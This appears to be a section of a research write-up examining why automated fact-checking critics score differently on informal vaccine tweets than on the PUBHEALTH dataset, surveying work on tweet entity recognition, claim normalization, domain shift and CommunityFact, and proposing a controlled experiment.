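The tweets differ from PUBHEALTH in more than style. There are far fewer of them (307 against 2,153), and they are more than twice as long on average (53.2 tokens against 23.8). Yet each tweet contains about as many numbers and only slightly more names, so the tweets have 2.4 names per 100 tokens, compared with 4.1 in PUBHEALTH. The extra text is presumably opinion, argument and further claims. Most of it is irrelevant to a number critic, but a topic critic needs it to determine what the reply should address.

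The evidence may matter more, because the same page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was used for every tweet. Suppose a tweet states that 53 people in Gibraltar died within ten days of getting Pfizer's vaccine. A general page about vaccines is unlikely to mention Gibraltar, so a model that uses only that page can only reply that the vaccines are safe. Some people would call that reply relevant and others would say it avoids the claim, and the critic and GPT-4o-mini could easily disagree about it too.

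It is also unclear how the topics are diverse. The tweets are all about vaccines for one disease, a narrower subject than PUBHEALTH's coverage of public health in general. Xu and colleagues may have meant that the tweets raise different issues, such as side effects, ingredients or government policy. But a narrow subject can make relevance harder to judge. A reply about vaccine ingredients shares much of its vocabulary with a claim about vaccine deaths, so it would be harder for a critic to reject than a reply about diet.

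Using the same page for every tweet adds to this difficulty. A sentence about ingredients is the right answer to one tweet and a topic error in reply to another, so the critic can't learn which sentences are usually relevant. It has to compare each reply with its tweet.

Because of these differences, comparing the two collections can't isolate the effect of informal language on critics' accuracy. The differences don't explain why the rating was low for Vicuna but not for LLaMA-2, since both models answered the same tweets from the same page.

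### How informal posts obscure what a reply must address

Better evidence comes from rewriting the same claim in several styles. *Face the Facts! Evaluating RAG-based Pipelines for Professional Fact-Checking* (Russo, Menini and colleagues, 2024) includes an example based on the claim "Face masks can cause low oxygen levels in the body." In the social-media version, the writer changes "oxygen" to "O2", adds hashtags and advises people to wear masks only if necessary. In an emotional version, the writer fears being harmed by wearing a mask.

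The neutral version makes only one claim, about oxygen, so a reply clearly has to address that claim. The social-media version also gives advice. A reply about how well masks prevent infection would address the advice but not the claim about oxygen, and a critic would have to decide whether that is a topic error.

The style of the claim can also change the reply. Russo and colleagues trained a separate copy of Llama 2 on each style. The copy trained on neutral claims answered in 12 words: "No, the evidence suggests that masks do not cause low oxygen levels." The social-media copy also rejected the claim about oxygen, but it took about 90 words and included thanks to the user, a citation of the World Health Organization on transmission, and a recommendation to see a doctor. A topic critic would flag much more in this reply. Part of the difference comes from training each copy to imitate replies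 in the matching style.

Sarcasm is also a problem, because the writer doesn't mean the words literally. In *SPOT*, Berriche, Nouri and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to find French Facebook comments that challenged a post, including ironic ones such as "Yeah, and I'm the Queen of England". Irony or humour contributed to 53 of its 360 mistakes. They don't report how many comments were ironic overall, so it isn't clear whether the classifier did worse on ironic comments than on others.

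The classifier relied heavily on individual words. About 77% of its false alarms were comments that contained critical wording but didn't challenge the post. One person wrote "This is ridiculous" about a report that identity cards would soon state people's religion, but believed the report and was angry about the policy. About half of the challenges it missed contained no explicit critical wording.

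A post may also make little sense without the article or conversation around it. When Berriche and colleagues gave their classifier this context, its F1 rose from 74.7% to 78.1%. The title of the linked article helped most, while the comment being answered didn't help. For GPT-4o-mini, which rated MisMitiFact's critics, context raised F1 from 53.4% to 55.9% when the prompt had no worked examples, but lowered it from 62.9% to 55.6% when the prompt included them. The task was to find challenges, not to check facts or relevance, but a topic critic also has to work out what a post means.

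### Finding names in tweets

An entity critic has to find the names in a text before it can check them, and finding names has long been harder in tweets than in news. *Analysis of Named Entity Recognition and Linking for Tweets* (2014) found that tools trained on news did poorly on tweets. *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition* (2017) found that names recur much less across Twitter collections than across news collections, so examples from one Twitter collection are less help in finding names in another.

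In *Annotating the Tweebank Corpus on Named Entity Recognition and Building NLP Models* (2022), Jiang, Hua and colleagues trained several systems to find names in tweets. SpaCy, the program Xu and colleagues used to find names for their planted errors, had an F1 of 52.2%. BERTweet, a language model pretrained on a large number of tweets, reached about 74%. For comparison, language models averaged 93.6% on a standard collection of news in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026).

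That gap exaggerates the effect of informal language, because the systems differ and people also have trouble labelling tweets. The raters in Jiang and colleagues' study agreed at an F1 of only 70.7%. They agreed more on people's names (84.6%) than on a mixed category that included film titles and slogans (50.9%). The labelling rules also excluded hashtags, so "BLM" counted as a name but "#BLM" did not. A critic can't always ignore hashtags, since "#PfizerVaccine" might be a post's only mention of the manufacturer.

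More recent work still treats social media as the harder case. Ul Haq, Rigoni and Sperduti (2025), in *LLMs as Data Annotators*, say that WNUT-17, a collection of social-media posts, is difficult because its text is noisy, its names are rare and it has few labelled examples. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, improved results by putting up to 500 labelled examples in the prompt. Nearly every language model they tested then matched or beat a smaller model trained on the full collection. This held for WNUT-17 as well as for news, but it doesn't show that tweets are as easy as news.

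Xu and colleagues' entity critic did almost as well on the tweets as on PUBHEALTH, so trouble with names is unlikely to explain the low topic rating. If spaCy missed many names in the crowd workers' replies to the tweets, the critic would have had fewer wrong names to train on and would probably have done worse.

### Fact-checking the same claims in three styles

Russo and colleagues also measured how style affects the search for evidence. They used versions of claims checked by the British organization Full Fact, written in a social-media style and six emotional styles. For each version, a search program had to find the matching fact-checking article.

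The table shows how often the right article came first. "Core claim" means that Llama 2 had first reduced the post to its main factual claim.

| Search method | Neutral | Social media | Emotional | Social media, core claim | Emotional, core claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 90.3% | 77.0% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 83.5% |
| Comparing embeddings | 90.5% | 79.9% | 83.9% | 80.1% | 84.6% |
| Both, then reranking | 96.6% | 93.7% | 90.5% | 93.7% | 90.5% |
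| Language-model embeddings | 96.0% | 93.7% | 93.8% | 91.4% | 93.2% |

Social-media wording lowered the word-matching score by 13.3 percentage points, but the language-model score by only 2.3. Each claim had the same correct article in every style, so this is good evidence that informal wording makes the search harder and that better methods remove most of the difficulty. These results may understate the problem with real posts. Russo (2026) explains in *Through Smoke and Mirrors of the Post-Truth Era* that ChatGPT wrote the informal versions and people edited them, so they probably contain fewer misspellings and less obscure slang than real tweets.

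The choice of evidence mattered much more than the style of the claim. A general CDC page, for example, is a poor substitute for a fact-check of the claim itself. In another test, Russo and colleagues removed the fact-checking articles and left only the sources that the fact-checkers had consulted. With the articles available, the language-model search always returned a relevant passage in its top ten results, whatever the style. With only the sources, it succeeded for 68.3% of neutral claims, 65.2% of social-media claims and 63.7% of emotional ones. Removing the articles therefore lowered the success rate on neutral claims by about 32 points, and social-media wording lowered it by another three.

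Replies to informal claims also scored lower for agreement with the evidence. Russo and colleagues used SummaC, a program that estimates how well a source supports a text. When the models had no training on these claims and received full articles, their replies averaged 0.35 for neutral claims, 0.32 for social-media claims and 0.31 for emotional ones. After training, the scores were 0.53, 0.33 and 0.31. Some of the drop may come from polite sentences such as "I understand your concern", which have no support in an article but aren't factual errors. A critic that treats unsupported sentences as errors would wrongly flag them.

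### Rewriting posts as plain claims

One remedy is to rewrite a post before checking it. CheckThat!, the fact-checking competition, made this a separate task in 2025. *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) describes the goal as a short, understandable statement of the post's central idea. According to *Reasoning-Guided Claim Normalization for Noisy Multilingual Social Media Posts* (2025), the task covered 20 languages, and the organizers supplied no training data for seven of them.

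The organizers scored each rewritten claim with METEOR, which measures how closely the claim matches a version written by a person. A good score therefore doesn't show that a critic would do better with the rewritten claim. A rewrite could also get a number wrong and still score well, as with other similarity scores.

Reducing a post to its central idea also discards its other claims. If a tweet about deaths in Gibraltar also states that vaccines cause infertility, the rewritten version might mention only the deaths. A reply about fertility would then look off topic, even though it answers part of the tweet.

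Russo and colleagues found that extracting the core claim helped only in some cases. With word matching, it raised the score for emotional claims by 5.7 points but for social-media claims by only 0.8. It slightly lowered the score of the language-model search on both, perhaps because the extra wording had done that search little harm and the extraction introduced mistakes. When only the fact-checkers' sources were available, extraction helped the language-model search with both styles, raising its success rate on social-media claims from 65.2% to 68.9%.

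Rewriting a claim can also change its meaning. In *CommunityFact*, Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to turn posts on X into claims that readers could understand without the original post. In one case, "the highest" became "among the highest", which can turn a false claim into a true one. A reply that refuted the post would then appear to deny something true. When they checked a sample, 9.7% of the labels conflicted with an independent judgment of the facts, and such changes were one of three recurring reasons.

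### Error detection in news, medicine and law

A critic may also do worse on subjects that its makers did not have in mind. Ramprasad, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains*, took 50 documents each from news, medical research and US legislation. GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL summarized them, and specialists in each field marked the summary sentences inconsistent with the source.

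The news summaries contained the most errors, despite covering less technical subjects. Ramprasad and colleagues suggest that the models' training data contained more about the news and that the models added details from it. The models also copied more from the medical papers, which makes mistakes less likely.

The automatic detectors showed the opposite pattern. The next table gives the rank correlation between each detector's scores and the specialists' findings.

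| Detector | News | Legislation | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| QuestEval | 0.45 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

All four detectors were much better on news, the subject researchers had mostly tested them on. The medical results are the least reliable, because those summaries contained few errors. If 45 of 50 summaries have no errors, the correlation depends almost entirely on where the detector ranks the other five. The legal results are harder to dismiss. These detectors and summarizers are several generations old, so the figures are better evidence that performance can depend on the subject than of how much it does today.

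This doesn't help explain MisMitiFact's ratings, since PUBHEALTH and the tweets are both about health. But it suggests that MisMitiFact's critics might rank differently on a subject such as law.

### CommunityFact: five languages and two subjects

*CommunityFact* gives more recent results. Its 15,992 claims, in five languages, are about politics or finance and come from posts on X that had received a Community Note. Volunteers write these corrections, and X shows them to everyone once users with differing views have rated them helpful. The claims are labelled true or false based on the notes. Singh and colleagues tested models on the 3,578 most recent claims.

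The table shows macro-F1 for two models that could search the web.

| Language | GPT-5-nano, politics | GPT-5-nano, finance | Grok-4.3, politics | Grok-4.3, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.2% | 74.0% | 86.1% | 83.1% |
| Spanish | 74.8% | 70.0% | 80.2% | 81.8% |
| French | 73.3% | 59.5% | 82.5% | 77.0% |
| Japanese | 79.2% | 83.6% | 88.5% | 92.5% |
| Portuguese | 76.2% | 69.4% | 83.0% | 81.7% |

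GPT-5-nano, Grok-4.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all did worst on French finance and best on Japanese finance. The gap was 24 points for GPT-5-nano and 15 for Grok-4.3. The test had only 106 French and 127 Japanese finance claims, so chance could produce a gap of roughly ten points, but it probably doesn't explain the full difference.

Neither subject was consistently harder. GPT-5-nano did worse on finance in every language except Japanese, but Grok-4.3's average scores for the two subjects were within a point of each other. The claims also differed between languages, so the French ones may have been harder to check, or the web may have had less useful evidence about them.

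In a test from Russo's thesis, Llama 3.1 replied to the same 245 false or misleading claims in eight European languages, using fact-checking articles either in the original language or in English translation. Translating the articles lowered the replies' word overlap with experts' replies from 0.325 to 0.302 without training, and from 0.387 to 0.336 with it. The language mismatch therefore had a modest effect, although word overlap is a crude measure of a reply's quality.

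Evidence again made a large difference in *CommunityFact*. Compared with reasoning alone, web search raised GPT-5-nano's overall score from 54.8% to 75.6% and Grok-4.3's from 71.6% to 83.8%. We can learn little about informal language from these results, because GPT-5.5 had already rewritten every post as a plain claim and left out claims that depended on an image or video.

### An experiment to separate the causes

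Researchers could separate the effects of wording and subject by collecting 200 claims about one vaccine and 200 about many subjects. Claims in the two sets should match in length and number of assertions. Each claim would have a formal and an informal version that assert the same things. Half of the pairs should start from real posts, because informal text written by a model may be too tidy.

Every claim would have its own evidence, and the same model would write all the replies. For each claim, human raters would select one relevant reply and one off-topic reply. The off-topic replies in both sets should discuss something else in the same evidence. Otherwise, topic errors might be easier to detect in the set with many subjects. The critic would judge each reply twice, once with the formal claim and once with the informal one. Since the reply and evidence stay the same, any consistent difference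 between the two judgments must come from the wording of the claim.

Suppose the critic's balanced accuracy came out as follows (the figures are invented).

| Claims | Formal | Informal |
|---|---|---|
| Many subjects | 86% | 80% |
| One vaccine | 84% | 70% |

Informal wording lowers accuracy by 6 points when the subjects vary and by 14 when they don't. The difference between those two drops is the interaction:

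(84 − 70) − (86 − 80) = 8 points

In this example, informal language harms accuracy, but varied subjects don't add to the harm. The critic is least accurate on informal claims about a single subject, which are more like the tweets. With 400 judgments in each cell, chance could produce an interaction of about 8 points, so confirming one of that size would require more claims. Using the same replies in both columns should reduce the noise somewhat.

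The researchers could then change the other conditions one at a time. They could have the model answer the informal claims directly, to see whether informal language makes the critic less accurate by changing the replies. To test the effect of the CDC page, they could replace each claim's evidence with one general page. They could also repeat the experiment with both Vicuna and LLaMA-2 to see whether the gap of 1.15 reappears, and have people label the replies to see whether Vicuna really goes off topic more often or the critic is just more likely to flag its replies.
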